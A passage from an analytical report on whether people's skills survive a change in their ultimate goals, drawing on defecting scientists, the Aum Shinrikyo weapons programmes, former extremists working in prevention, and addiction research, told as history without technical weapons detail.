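The objections apply least to Alibek. He gave up a senior position and his home, and he spent years working against the kind of programme he had once helped to run. Neither government forced him to. His ultimate goal could still have stayed the same, such as protecting people from attack, and he could have changed only his mind about who threatened whom. The collapse of the Soviet Union also gave him less reason to stay. But his allegiance seems to have changed more deeply than von Braun's, and less because of outside pressure than Qian's.

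The evidence about his performance is the weakest of the group. It supports the claim that facts learned for one purpose can immediately serve the opposite one, which even most defenders of the co-formation view would accept. It gives little indication of whether his judgement, attention or research ability survived intact.

Von Braun's case has the reverse problem. His rockets are the best record of performance, but his goal of reaching Mars hardly changed. Combining the two cases doesn't solve this, because his skills might not have survived if he had given up that goal.

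The famous cases may also be unrepresentative. Governments recruited these people because they were already exceptional, and historians wrote about them because they went on to do something important. A defector whose work collapsed within a year would probably have left few records and no biography. Even so, the successes rule out the most extreme form of the co-formation view, in which a change of allegiance always ruins a person's skills. A loss of 10 or 20 percent is still possible, and it would be hard to notice in someone as able as Pontecorvo.

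## Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the quality of their weapons work

The best-documented scientists who changed countries mostly kept their goals, but the scientists and doctors who joined Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, gave up careers and families for a religious mission that ended in mass murder. They worked on both biological and chemical weapons, with very different results.

### The sect and its scientists

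Shoko Asahara, a partially blind yoga teacher born Chizuo Matsumoto, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and turned it into a religion. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the nonproliferation researcher Philipp Bleek describes how Asahara first said that he and his followers could prevent an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 election, when the sect spent millions of dollars on its candidates and won hardly any votes.

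By 1995, Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, told the writer Lawrence Shainberg that fewer than 3,000 of them were full-time devotees living in its communities, and that most ordinary members knew nothing about the weapons. Roughly a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes. The table lists five members with scientific or medical training who worked on the weapons or used them.

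| Member | Training | Work for the sect |
|---|---|---|
| Seiichi Endo | Veterinary medicine, then virology | Led the biological programme |
| Masami Tsuchiya | Chemistry | Led the chemical work |
| Tomomasa Nakagawa | Medicine | Was Asahara's doctor and helped to make nerve gas |
| Ikuo Hayashi | Heart surgery | Released nerve gas on a subway train |
| Ken'ichi Hirose | Physics | Released nerve gas on a subway train |

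Hayashi had the most distinguished career of the five. According to The Japan Times (1998), he worked at a hospital in Detroit and then ran a national hospital in Japan, but came to feel that modern medicine lacked something. He looked for it in another new religion before joining Aum in 1989.

*A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant*, a journalist's account based on years of attending the trials, describes a physics graduate who had accepted Aum's teachings but did not intend to devote his life to them. He had been offered a research job at a leading company, but after Asahara asked him who would save the world if young people like him did not, he turned it down and cut himself off from his family. Six years later he took part in the subway attack.

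Life in the sect strengthened this kind of commitment. Intense yoga gave many members visions or a feeling of great energy, which they credited to Asahara. They slept very little, heard no outside news and learned to fear eternal damnation if they disobeyed. In later years the leaders also gave them LSD and other drugs. Members came to see any doubt about Asahara's instructions, even doubt based on scientific knowledge, as a sign of spiritual immaturity.

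### Whether their ultimate goals changed

The followers' sacrifices suggest that their conversions were deep. Lifton thought that followers aimed to merge with their guru, so that his will became theirs. Such a goal would govern almost everything else a person wanted. Tsuchiya's commitment was strong. Fair Observer describes a former member who helped more than 30 people leave Aum but tried and failed to persuade Tsuchiya a few years before the subway attack.

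However, many recruits had wanted to help people from the start, and the sect told them that they were still helping. Asahara taught that if a guru ordered someone's death, the killing was an act of compassion because it improved the victim's next life. In *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial*, the film-maker Tatsuya Mori (2018) describes interviewing six of the condemned men in prison, including Hirose, who told him that during the attack he kept reminding himself it was for the salvation of the world. A surgeon who had always wanted to save people could join in a massacre believing that he was still saving them. His beliefs about what saves people would have changed, but not his ultimate goal.

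Some former members went back because they feared damnation, and those who had already committed crimes for the sect also had a practical reason to stay. After the police raids of 1995, 80 to 90 percent of members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. This suggests that for many people the new goal did not last long without the group. The inner circle had probably changed more than the average Dutch or Chinese convert, but it is hard to say how much of that change was in their goals rather than in their beliefs or fears.

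### What the two programmes achieved

The biological programme failed. Members tried repeatedly to spread disease or poison in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

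In June 1994, members released sarin, a nerve gas from the chemical programme, in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people at the time. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article about a book by the head of the police investigation, puts the toll at 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Members also attacked individual opponents with VX, another nerve agent, killing one man and nearly killing the father of the former member who had tried to help Tsuchiya.

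The chemical programme also failed by its own standards. Lifton said that Asahara had planned a far larger attack for November 1995, which he hoped would start a third world war. The subway attack was a hurried response to news of a coming police raid. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, a 1996 journal article, estimated that better work could have caused tens of thousands of casualties. We can't judge from the low quality of a rushed job how well the same people could have worked with more time.

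There is much less evidence about the biological programme. Japanese investigators concentrated on the weapons that had killed people. Apparently nobody interviewed the key members in detail about the other weapons until a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, did so for a study published in 2011. Endo, whose skills matter most here, refused to take part.

### A virologist working with bacteria

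Danzig's main explanation was that Endo had the wrong training. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report about the study, quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Endo, a virologist, didn't have it. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, agrees that Endo lacked the relevant tacit knowledge.

Tsuchiya's work for the sect was closer to what he had studied than Endo's was. This fits the evidence on German workers and on scientists who changed subject, whose losses grew the further they moved. Experts can do significantly worse even in another branch of their own field, so Endo's move from viruses to bacteria could have hurt his work, though it may look short to an outsider because both cause disease. He also had no experienced colleague to correct him.

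Danzig also thought that chemistry depends less on this kind of feel, if the chemist has suitable training. That makes the comparison harder to interpret, because Endo was working further from his own subject than Tsuchiya, and in a subject that is harder to learn from documents. If the two men had swapped fields, Tsuchiya might have failed as badly as Endo did.

We also don't know how good Endo was at virology. He may have been a poor scientist in any subject, and with only one leader in each program, a difference in talent could explain much of the difference in results. Nakagawa's part in the chemical work doesn't settle the matter. He was a doctor who had also moved away from his training, and he helped make a weapon that worked, but he was assisting a trained chemist, whereas Endo had to lead.

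### The guru and the group

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, puts more of the blame on the sect, arguing that cults may be especially bad at weapons work because a paranoid, fantasy-filled and sometimes violent atmosphere discourages sound scientific judgement.

Aum's members entertained many fantastical ideas, including plasma guns that could turn a human body into atoms and giant mirrors in space. Several of them travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for a machine that could cause earthquakes. Asahara moved people from one project to another, and Bleek thinks that he revived the biological programme in 1992 on a whim. Senior members exaggerated their progress to win Asahara's favour, and he had little chance of finding out because no outside scientists checked the work.

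Fear of the police also caused interruptions. In 1990, officers arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The others expected a raid and dismantled both weapons programmes, although the police did not know about either programme. People who keep stopping and moving can lose know-how they have only just gained.

These conditions could have ruined the scientists' work even if their skills were intact. Weeks of little sleep impair anyone's thinking, and LSD affects laboratory workers whatever their goals. Employees at ordinary companies also hide bad news from a boss they fear. Secrecy is more closely connected to the goal, because anyone planning mass murder has to hide it. But secrecy mainly deprives people of advice and criticism, and they could use their skills normally again if it ended.

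Aum's demand that members distrust their own scientific knowledge is the best evidence here for the co-formation view. A scientist who has learned to treat a technical objection as a spiritual failing may stop noticing that a plan is absurd. That would be a loss of judgement caused by the new faith, even if the scientist's technical skills were unaffected. Aristotle similarly argued that vice corrupts practical wisdom but not knowledge of geometry. However, the scientists may have noticed the problems and kept quiet, and nobody recorded what they privately thought about the earthquake machine.

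The sect's faults also can't explain by themselves why the chemical programme did so much better than the biological one. Tsuchiya and Endo served the same guru and depended on the same money. The faults would explain the difference only if they harmed biology more than chemistry. They may have, since constant interruptions are worse for someone who still has a lot to learn.

### How hard the work would have been for anyone

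Governments have also found biological weapons difficult to develop. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses a book by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that compares Aum with four state programmes. The United States worked on such weapons for almost three decades without producing one that suited its armed forces. The Soviet Union spent more and also fell short of its aims. Iraq and South Africa achieved much less.

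The scientists in these programmes had not joined an apocalyptic sect, and most were better qualified than Aum's. If they struggled, the difficulty of the task could explain Endo's failure without his religious conversion. But the American and Soviet programmes did produce weapons, whereas Aum's produced nothing that worked. The difficulty of the task doesn't show that Endo did as well as a virologist outside the sect would have done.

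Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that management matters as much as materials, and that secrecy, fear and political interference damaged most of these programmes. One of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objected that if the Soviet system was so bad at using knowledge, it is hard to understand how it achieved anything. He suggested that the Soviet programme was so large and fragmented that its scientists could avoid some of Moscow's interference, while the few people in Iraq's programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's attention.

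Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Soviet scientists were far from free, and that some laboratory directors had protected good work despite the system. She added that the South African programme had complete freedom from politicians, and its director used it to enrich himself. In her view, no single factor decides the outcome.

Hymans also pointed out that Iraq started with reasonably good scientists and then replaced them with loyal members of the ruling party. The loyalists would have done worse than the scientists they replaced, but only because the government had chosen them for their loyalty. Comparing Aum's scientists with others could raise the same problem, because Asahara had to use whichever scientists joined him, while a government or a company could have looked for a specialist in bacteria.

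### Whether some members held back

Someone who secretly doesn't want to kill people might do bad work on purpose, in which case poor results wouldn't be evidence of lost skill. Hayashi released the gas, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cult Doctor Reportedly Tells of His Part in Subway Attack* (1995), he told police that he felt "pangs of conscience" on the train and could not refuse an order. *A Guilty Verdict for the Last Aum Defendant* claims that none of the five attackers showed any reluctance. Both accounts may be right, because Hayashi could have hidden his feelings, but he also had an obvious reason to tell the police about his conscience.

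Bleek thinks the biological programme more likely failed because the members never obtained anything harmful than because someone sabotaged it, as one theory holds. The leaders returned to the project after each failure, and some of them took part in the attacks. Members facing execution would also have had good reason to say they had deliberately prevented deaths, but Bleek reports no such claim.

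It seems more likely that some people cared more about Asahara's approval than about the weapons. A man who reported a false success might please his guru, but then nobody could fix the problem. His work would suffer because of what he wanted, even if his skills were intact. The scientists' day-to-day goal would then have differed from the sect's official one.

### What the difference between the programmes can show

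The chemists' results also count against the most extreme form of the co-formation view. Tsuchiya had devoted his life to the sect, and he could still do difficult chemistry. He may have lost some ability, but we can't tell, because nobody compared his work for Aum with his work before he joined. The number of deaths is a very rough measure of a chemist's skill, since it also depends on many other people and on chance.

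We can learn much less about goals from the difference between the two programmes, because both leaders had converted. To find out how conversion affected them, we would need to compare them with similar scientists who had never joined Aum.

| | Chemist doing chemistry | Virologist working with bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Joined the sect** | Killed people, but fell short of Asahara's plans | Caused no known casualties |
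| **Never joined** | No comparison available | No comparison available |

If a virologist outside the sect would also have failed in the same conditions, conversion made no visible difference, and Aum's results would not count against the swappable-goal view. But if such a virologist would have learned to work with bacteria in a year or two, the results would suggest that a new goal can leave old skills intact while making new ones harder to learn. Tsuchiya could rely mostly on what he had learned before he joined, whereas Endo had to learn a new subject inside a group that punished doubt.

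Researchers could test this indirectly by finding out how long virologists normally take to become competent with harmless bacteria in an ordinary laboratory. If they usually need several years and a good teacher, Endo's training would be enough to explain his failure. If most manage it in a few months, the sect would be a more likely cause, although researchers would still have to separate the effects of its goals from those of fear and lack of sleep.

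### Nakagawa's later work

Some of the scientists used their abilities again after they turned against Asahara. While awaiting execution, Hirose wrote mathematics books for schoolchildren. Nakagawa, the doctor who had helped make sarin, assisted researchers studying poisons.

Anthony Tu, a toxicologist at Colorado State University, visited Nakagawa in prison and encouraged him to write about what he knew. Nakagawa did so in a memoir published in a Japanese chemistry monthly. WWRN's *Former Aum cultist publishes memoir on gas attacks, Asahara* quotes Nakagawa's judgement that Asahara was a criminal first and a religious leader second.

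In February 2017, attackers killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. Nakagawa wrote to Tu on 22 February that the poison might be VX, two days before the Malaysian police announced that they had found it (Japan Times, 2017). Malaysia's counterterrorism unit later asked Nakagawa about the poison, and he sent them articles he had written.

The knowledge Nakagawa gained while working for Aum was useful to people investigating a killing more than twenty years later. This fits the swappable-goal view, and so does his apparent ability to reason carefully about evidence again after years in a sect that discouraged it. But working out what poisoned someone is a normal task for a doctor, so it was close to his original training. He also had no laboratory in prison, and a correct guess in a letter can't show whether he had kept any practical skill.

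Nakagawa's goals seem to have changed. The courts finalised his death sentence in 2011, so he had little to gain by helping, and all six men Mori interviewed said they deserved to die. The Japan Times (2020) describes a letter in English that he wrote on death row to "future terrorists". He asked them to stop of their own accord and warned that they would fall into deep despair if they saw the results of their attacks.

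## Skills carried into extremist groups and out again

Some people who join violent movements bring skills they learned as criminals or soldiers, and some who leave find work persuading others to leave. A former recruiter who counsels people on their way out uses knowledge gained in the movement to work against it. Ken Alibek did the same with his knowledge of the Soviet weapons programme when he explained it to American officials.

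### What recruits brought with them

In *Criminal Pasts, Terrorist Futures* (2016), Basra and Neumann studied 79 European jihadists who had committed crimes before they radicalised. Most had been young, local offenders. They brought easier access to weapons, ways of avoiding police attention and familiarity with violence.

The first two depended more on contacts than on personal ability. Only three of the 79 had committed identity theft before they became jihadists. When the network behind the Paris and Brussels attacks of 2015 and 2016 needed false papers, it went to a professional forger, who probably took its members for ordinary criminals. Someone who adopts a new ultimate goal can keep his contacts, but that tells us little about whether he keeps his skills.

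Familiarity with violence is closer to a personal quality. About 65 percent of the sample had committed violent crimes, as had 80 percent of the 30 men involved in plots in Europe. Basra and Neumann think that routine violence makes terrorism a smaller step. But this concerns willingness more than skill, and without a comparison group of jihadists who had no criminal past, we can't tell whether the former criminals were more capable.

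It is also unclear how many of these men changed their goals. Some wanted to atone for their sins. Abderrozak Benarabe, a long-time criminal from Copenhagen, said that prayer alone could not make up for what he had done. Recruiters told others that God allowed them to steal from unbelievers, so they could go on stealing and give some of the money to the cause. *Religious Redemption as the Motivation for the Jihadist Crime-Terrorism Nexus* argues that Basra and Neumann pay too little attention to the first group's break with their past. The second group's thefts fit the swappable-goal view, but they are an easy case for it, because the thieves may have just added a cause to the life they already wanted.

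Former Iraqi officers brought more specialised skills to Islamic State. The American-led occupation dissolved Iraq's army in 2003, and some of its officers later held senior military and intelligence posts in the group. One of them, Samir al-Khlifawi, had been a colonel in air defence intelligence. According to papers that Der Spiegel described in 2015, he planned how the group would infiltrate and control Syrian towns, which was fairly close to his old work.

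His ability to plan and organise evidently carried over, but his ultimate goal may not have changed. Some officers had become devout before they joined, and others may mainly have wanted to regain the power they lost in 2003. Islamic State's early victories are a poor measure of the officers' skill, because the Iraqi units that fled Mosul in 2014 were badly led and short of men.

### What formers are supposed to offer

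People who work in prevention call someone who has left an extremist group a "former". Former right-wing extremists founded EXIT in Sweden in 1998, and it pairs each client with a coach who was once part of the extreme right. Bernd Wagner, an ex-detective in the police, and Ingo Hasselbach, an ex-neo-Nazi, founded EXIT-Germany in 2000. Formers have given talks in schools across Germany since the 2000s.

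Life After Hate, an American charity, employs former extremists as mentors alongside licensed professionals. Its *Confronting the Mental Health Realities of Successful Exit from VFRE* (2022) estimates that many clients need 12 to 18 months or more of support to leave violent far-right extremism.

*The Role of Formers in Countering Violent Extremism* (Tapley and Clubb, 2019) explains that former extremists ("formers") are attractive because they seem credible, know the movement and its ideology, and represent redemption. Of these, only the knowledge is learned. Credibility depends on the audience, and a former could have it without doing anything well. Public speaking and sensing what a recruit needs are skills in the full sense, because an observer could measure how well a former does them.

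*When Good Intentions Are Not Enough* (Christensen, 2015) describes how coaches at EXIT relied on a "sense of the game" from their own years in the movement to assess people who asked for help. A coach with that background might notice, for example, that a new client is still repeating slogans to impress someone. The study draws on two months of fieldwork in 2012 and interviews with 15 clients and staff.

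But the coaches also needed skills that the movement had not taught them. One coach, Jeff, worked with a man who had killed someone and who flew into a rage over almost nothing. A colleague said the man no longer got into a fight every time he entered a pub, and credited both Jeff's bond with him and Jeff's year of training in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change habitual thoughts and reactions. Christensen concludes that a shared past is crucial at first but not enough on its own.

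*How extremist experiences become valuable knowledge in EXIT programmes* adds that former neo-Nazis had to change how they saw themselves before they could support anyone else. If the simplest version of the swappable-goal view were right, they should have been able to use their knowledge straight away. However, coaching was also new to them, and most people need time to learn a new task.

### Whether audiences trust formers

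In *Don't Kill the Messenger*, Koehler, Clubb and colleagues (2023) gave 2,082 British adults the same short warning about far-right recruitment. Each read that it came from a former right-wing extremist, a victim of far-right violence, a social worker or a police officer, except for a control group that saw no source. Everyone rated the text for trustworthiness, accuracy, fairness, completeness and bias.

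The police officer scored highest, about a fifth of a standard deviation above the former extremist. The source of the message accounted for only 1 percent of the variation in ratings, so it made little difference to most readers. *Lived Experience and Messenger Credibility* (Koehler, Becker and Clubb, 2025) repeated the experiment with 2,004 German adults, and former extremists did better.

| Source of the message | Britain | Germany |
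|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Above average | Above average |
| Social worker | About average | Above average |
| Former extremist | About average | Above average |
| Victim | About average | Below average |
| No source given | Below average | Less credible than police, social workers and formers |

CNA's *Choosing Credible Messengers for Preventing Violent Extremism* (2026), a summary for practitioners, reports that the German study found no significant difference in credibility between former extremists, police and social workers. The study's abstract suggests that professionals may be more credible than people with lived experience. Both could be right, because the group with lived experience includes victims, whose low ratings would pull down its average.

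People who support using former extremists as messengers mainly hope to reach those who sympathise with extremists. The British study measured this sympathy with three questions about immigrants and other cultures. Respondents who gave the most hostile answers found the former extremist less credible than respondents did on average. Koehler and colleagues therefore doubt that former extremists are suitable messengers for a far-right audience.

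However, these readers also distrusted the message when it had no source. By the study's estimates, someone one standard deviation more hostile to immigration than average would rate the unattributed message at about −0.39, the former extremist's at −0.22 and the police officer's at 0.01, where 0 is the overall average. Naming a former extremist may have helped slightly, though naming the police helped more. Also, someone who dislikes immigration is not necessarily close to joining a violent group.

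Clubb and Galloway (2024), in *Are "Former" Extremists Credible Messengers in P/CVE?*, reply that the British result doesn't mean formers can't be credible. I think they are right, because everyone in the experiment read the same words. The experiment tested the label "former" and left out anything a particular former might do well, such as telling a story or answering a hostile question. These experiments therefore measure reputation and provide little evidence about skill.

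### What happened in schools

Giving talks in schools takes skill. In *A former right-wing extremist in school-based prevention work*, Walsh and Gansewig (2019) evaluated a three-hour session by a German man in his forties who had spent more than ten years in right-wing extremist circles and then led a criminal biker club. They randomly assigned 50 school classes to have the session or not, and compared 564 pupils about five and a half months later.

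Right after the session, 90 percent of the pupils gave him an A or a B, and 80 percent said they had learned something. But it had no detectable effect on extremist attitudes or delinquency. Months later, 36 percent of the pupils who had heard him said they knew of groups in which right-wingers organise, compared with 32 percent of those who had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

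The former extremist evidently could hold a class's attention, at least when he asked questions or set up a role play. Some pupils lost interest during the long monologue about his life, the part that only someone with his past could give. Walsh and Gansewig did not expect a single session to change anyone's views, so the result is better evidence about short talks than about his ability. Their findings also concern only one man.

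In *Preventing Extremism with Extremists*, Parker and Lindekilde (2020) evaluated a Danish stage show in which five former extremists each spoke for about ten minutes from a script by a theatre company. They surveyed 1,931 young people, some before the show and some after it. Those who had seen it were slightly better at recognising recruitment techniques and more confident about responding to extremism, but slightly less politically tolerant.

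The show also seemed to reduce support for violence. To avoid asking directly, the researchers gave some participants a list of four items and others the same list plus "violence against public authorities or politicians". Participants said only how many items they found legitimate. Before the show, the average count was 0.34 higher for the longer list, which implies that about 34 percent accepted such violence. After the show, the difference was 0.09, or about 9 percent. Roughly half of this fall came from higher counts on the shorter list, which didn't mention such violence, so chance differences between the groups may have exaggerated the effect.

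Neither trial compared former extremists with other speakers. The comparison groups had no session or show, so a good teacher or a professional actor might have done just as well. The small gain in recognising recruitment techniques suggests that the former extremists' knowledge was useful, but the theatre company may also have contributed.

Some practitioners worry that such talks attract pupils to extremism. Staff at EXIT in Sweden began to question their school lectures partly because some listeners seemed more fascinated than discouraged. Walsh and Gansewig found no sign of this. Three percent of the pupils who had heard the German speaker thought life in the right-wing scene would be cool, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

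### Whether formers help anyone leave

A former extremist who impresses audiences may still be unable to help someone leave a group. A 2021 systematic review, cited by Koehler and colleagues, found no study that had clearly evaluated the effectiveness of formers. In *On the Role of Formers in Violent Extremism Tertiary Prevention Programs*, McBride, Stern and Spurrell (2025) also found little support in the research for employing them. They brought together 12 American prevention experts who had worked with formers. The experts supported employing formers but had many reservations about qualifications, training and the kinds of work formers should do.

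Evaluations of exit programmes have often measured outcomes other than whether clients left their groups. RTI's *FY2020 Targeted Violence Terrorism Prevention (TVTP) Grant Evaluation* examined Life After Hate's work, but it measured outcomes only for the training of mental health and law enforcement professionals, by comparing trainees' test results before and after the course.

RTI's *Researching and Evaluating Terrorism Prevention* describes a newer study that recruits people through Life After Hate while they are leaving extremist groups. It should give a better picture of how people leave than memories recorded years later. But if everyone in the study receives help, it won't show how many would have left without it.

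Christensen notes that most extreme groups have high turnover and that most members leave at some point, so a programme could truthfully report that nine out of ten clients had left and still have made no difference. Researchers could test whether former extremists in particular help by randomly assigning clients to either a former extremist or an equally well-trained person with no extremist past, then comparing the clients' violence and contact with the group over several years.

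There is some evidence that clients can trust people who were never extremists. Koehler and colleagues describe an evaluation of a programme for right-wing extremists in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, where clients reported that they trusted the programme even though the intelligence service runs it. This shows that a shared past isn't always necessary, but not that former extremists would do worse.

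Former extremists tend to recommend using people like themselves to combat violent extremism. *Combating Violent Extremism* reports interviews with 10 Canadian former right-wing extremists, who thought credible people who had left should help, together with families, teachers and the police. The interviewees know what it is like to leave, but they may overrate the kind of help they could offer.

### Training, honesty and the old identity

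Some organisations that employ formers also make the criticism that experience is not the same as training. Life After Hate accepts that having left a movement doesn't mean someone can help others to leave, and calls for mentors to have training and supervision. The Radicalisation Awareness Network's *Dos and don'ts of involving formers in PVE/CVE work* offers guidelines for employers. Training and supervision are sensible precautions, but they make it harder to tell which of a mentor's abilities came from the movement. If a former does well after a year's course, the course may be the main reason.

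Employers also can't be sure that a former's goals have changed. Koehler and colleagues point out that there is no agreed length of time after which someone counts as a former, and no conclusive way to prove that someone has given up an ideology. Some critics think that certain formers mainly want money or publicity, which would give them a reason to exaggerate their past. Before the German school trial, a staff member at the state's exit programme vouched for the speaker's break with extremism, but the speaker was the only source for much of his life story.

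People still in an extremist movement may see a former member who has plainly renounced it as a traitor. A former member who keeps some visible links to the movement may be more persuasive, but is also a greater risk because he may go back. The links that make him useful can therefore be evidence that his goals have only partly changed.

The work may also keep people attached to an identity they are trying to leave. EXIT's staff avoid calling their clients "formers" for this reason. Its coaches seem to have avoided the problem, since Christensen reports that they came to see themselves as coaches. Robert Örell, a former, has led exit programmes and training for almost 20 years, according to VORTEX, a research network on radicalisation. He has presumably learned far more about helping people leave from that work than from his time in the movement.

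### Old thinking under new beliefs

In *The True Believer* (1951), the American writer Eric Hoffer argued that mass movements are interchangeable, because someone ready to join one is usually ready to join others. He thought it was easier for a fanatical communist to become a fascist or a Catholic than to become a moderate liberal. In his 1950 essay *The Ex-Communist's Conscience*, the historian Isaac Deutscher, whom the Polish Communist Party had expelled in 1932, similarly complained that the typical ex-communist remained a sectarian who still saw the world in black and white but had swapped the colours.

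If they were right, a style of thought can survive a change of goal. That would fit the swappable-goal view, because the person would be applying the same mental habits to a new cause. It would also fit the case of Masha, the atheist who still sorted her lunch into meat and dairy.

Neither Hoffer nor Deutscher measured anyone's thinking. Deutscher was reviewing a book of essays by well-known writers, and ex-communists who had lost interest in politics were unlikely to contribute. The ten autobiographies by former right-wing extremists in *Extremist group exits* have a similar limitation, because people who write about leaving a movement may be those who still think about it most.

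The psychologist Milton Rokeach designed a dogmatism scale to measure how closed people's minds are, whatever they believe. In his book *The Open and Closed Mind* (1960), a small group of British communists scored higher than supporters of other parties. But they were still communists, so their scores can't show what happens to dogmatism when people leave.

In the Dutch study of religious conversion, openness fell among people who left Christianity, which is slight evidence against the idea that leaving a belief system opens the mind. But low openness isn't the same as dogmatism, and most of these people had presumably belonged to ordinary churches.

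*Former Right-Wing Extremists' Continued Struggle for Self-transformation After an Exit Program* (Christensen, 2019) gives more detailed evidence, mainly about Eva, who had spent four years in a neo-Nazi group and had left ten years before the interview. While she was leaving, she saw her coach during the day and her old friends in the evening. She already thought her friends' usual talk was nonsense, but when they began it she felt an urge to repeat it, a habit that had outlasted the belief, as Masha's had.

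At EXIT, Eva stopped ranking people as superior or inferior and began to explain immigrants' difficulties by poverty and segregation, so she did more than reverse her earlier views. She also said that she had never been so confused, which suggests that she had not exchanged one certainty for another. Her coach may have influenced this by asking questions and letting her draw her own conclusions instead of giving her a new doctrine.

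EXIT's staff believe that people usually join for other reasons and pick up extremist views by taking part, and RTI reports the same of American groups. This partly supports the co-formation view, since members would be learning the movement's values along with its habits. Christensen argues that some of those habits persist for years and work badly in ordinary life. People who settled arguments with violence inside the group may not know another way to settle them after they leave. That difficulty could come from the change of surroundings, even if the change of goals damaged no skill.

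The speaker in the German school trial also seems to have kept some of his old manner. Observers noted that he used potentially degrading words, such as "gypsies", while warning pupils against racism. But many people who have never joined an extremist group use such words, so this is weak evidence that he still thought like an extremist.

Eva's case counts against Deutscher's description as a general rule, but not against Hoffer's claim about people who go from one movement to another. To test that claim, researchers could compare former members who join a new movement with those who don't. They would need dogmatism scores from before either group left, because people who were already more dogmatic may be more likely to look for another movement.

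## What addiction does to skills

Eva, the former neo-Nazi, felt an urge to repeat things she no longer believed. Many people with an addiction have a much stronger version of this conflict, because they crave a drug they sincerely want to give up. An addiction can also take up someone's days as completely as a new faith. But addiction is harder to interpret than conversion, because drugs can damage people's abilities directly, regardless of their goals.

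### Whether addiction creates a terminal goal

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that the brain produces "wanting" and liking separately. "Wanting" is their term for the pull of a drug and of things associated with it, such as a lighter or a street corner. Liking is the pleasure the drug gives. "Wanting" depends on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, but liking does not. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in two reward-related areas of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating, drinking or seeking any reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths.

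On this theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people react more strongly to drug cues, sometimes for years. They may want the drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before. They can even want it without being aware of it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose or another for salt water. They often insisted that both were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

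A pull like this comes in bursts that depend on the surroundings, so it isn't quite a terminal goal. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't have a cigarette, and start to crave one shortly before landing. Someone whose ultimate goal was smoking would presumably mind going without it for the whole flight.

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* describes a related distinction. His unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he does not endorse. Frankfurt's willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The willing addict has probably gained a terminal goal, whereas the unwilling one has gained a powerful desire and kept the goals he had. Wentworth's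 guess that people have two evaluators of plans would fit the unwilling addict well, since the drug might have taken over only the short-sighted one.

For other people, the drug may be only a means of relief. In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Hogarth (2020) argues that people choose drugs largely because they expect them to relieve bad feelings. In one experiment, smokers smoked until they had had enough, and the researchers then tried to raise or lower their mood. The group they tried to cheer up chose tobacco less often than before, while smokers whose mood got worse chose it more often, although they had just smoked. If relief is the aim, a smoker who found an equally good way to feel better should lose interest in cigarettes.

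Robinson and Berridge agree that many people use drugs for relief, but point out that some relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and without feeling distressed. They may be describing different people from those Hogarth describes. By the standard this report uses for conversion, addiction counts as a change of goal if getting the drug governs most of what someone does, as it plainly does for some heavy users. But many of these users still want to stop.

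### Planning for the next dose

In *Taking Care of Business* (1969), the anthropologist Edward Preble and the economist John Casey described how heroin users in New York spent their days. Each day, a user had to raise money, find a seller and avoid both the police and thieves. *Taking Care of Business in a Male-Dominated Drug Economy* explains that Preble and Casey portrayed users as resourceful people who made active decisions, although they left out women. Many people at the time thought of heroin users as passive and weak.

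Later research found a similar pattern. Hanson, Beschner and colleagues (1985) studied 124 Black men who regularly used heroin in New York and three other American cities. *"Taking Care of Business" Updated*, Walters's chapter in their book on the study, reports that these daily users spent most of their time getting the money and contacts they needed.

This looks like Wentworth's planner with a new goal. Someone who once worked out how to pay the rent now works out how to pay for heroin, and seems to use the same general abilities to do it. However, nobody had measured how resourceful these people were before they took heroin. Users who couldn't cope were probably more likely to be in prison, in hospital or dead by the time researchers came looking for participants. The users they studied may also have learned their methods on the street, which would mean they had gained new skills rather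 than redirected old ones.

In *Are cocaine-seeking "habits" necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) first taught rats to operate a wheel, a lever and a nose port to get banana-flavoured food. Then 34 of the rats had to solve a new puzzle every day for 20 days to get cocaine. In one puzzle, a rat had to press the lever four times and then turn the wheel twice, and a fifth press sent it back to the start. A rat that succeeded could take cocaine for five minutes.

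The rats first learned to operate the devices for food and later used them to get cocaine, which fits the swappable-goal view. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the skill carried over at once. The rats first spent days pressing a different lever for cocaine. The puzzles then began with a single response and gradually became harder, because rats in pilot studies couldn't master them otherwise. Cocaine was also an additional reward, and the rats presumably wanted food as much as before. They got better at each puzzle during the day, though even late in a session they responded correctly only about 45 percent of the time. They started each day no better than they had started the day before, but the increasing difficulty could have hidden some improvement.

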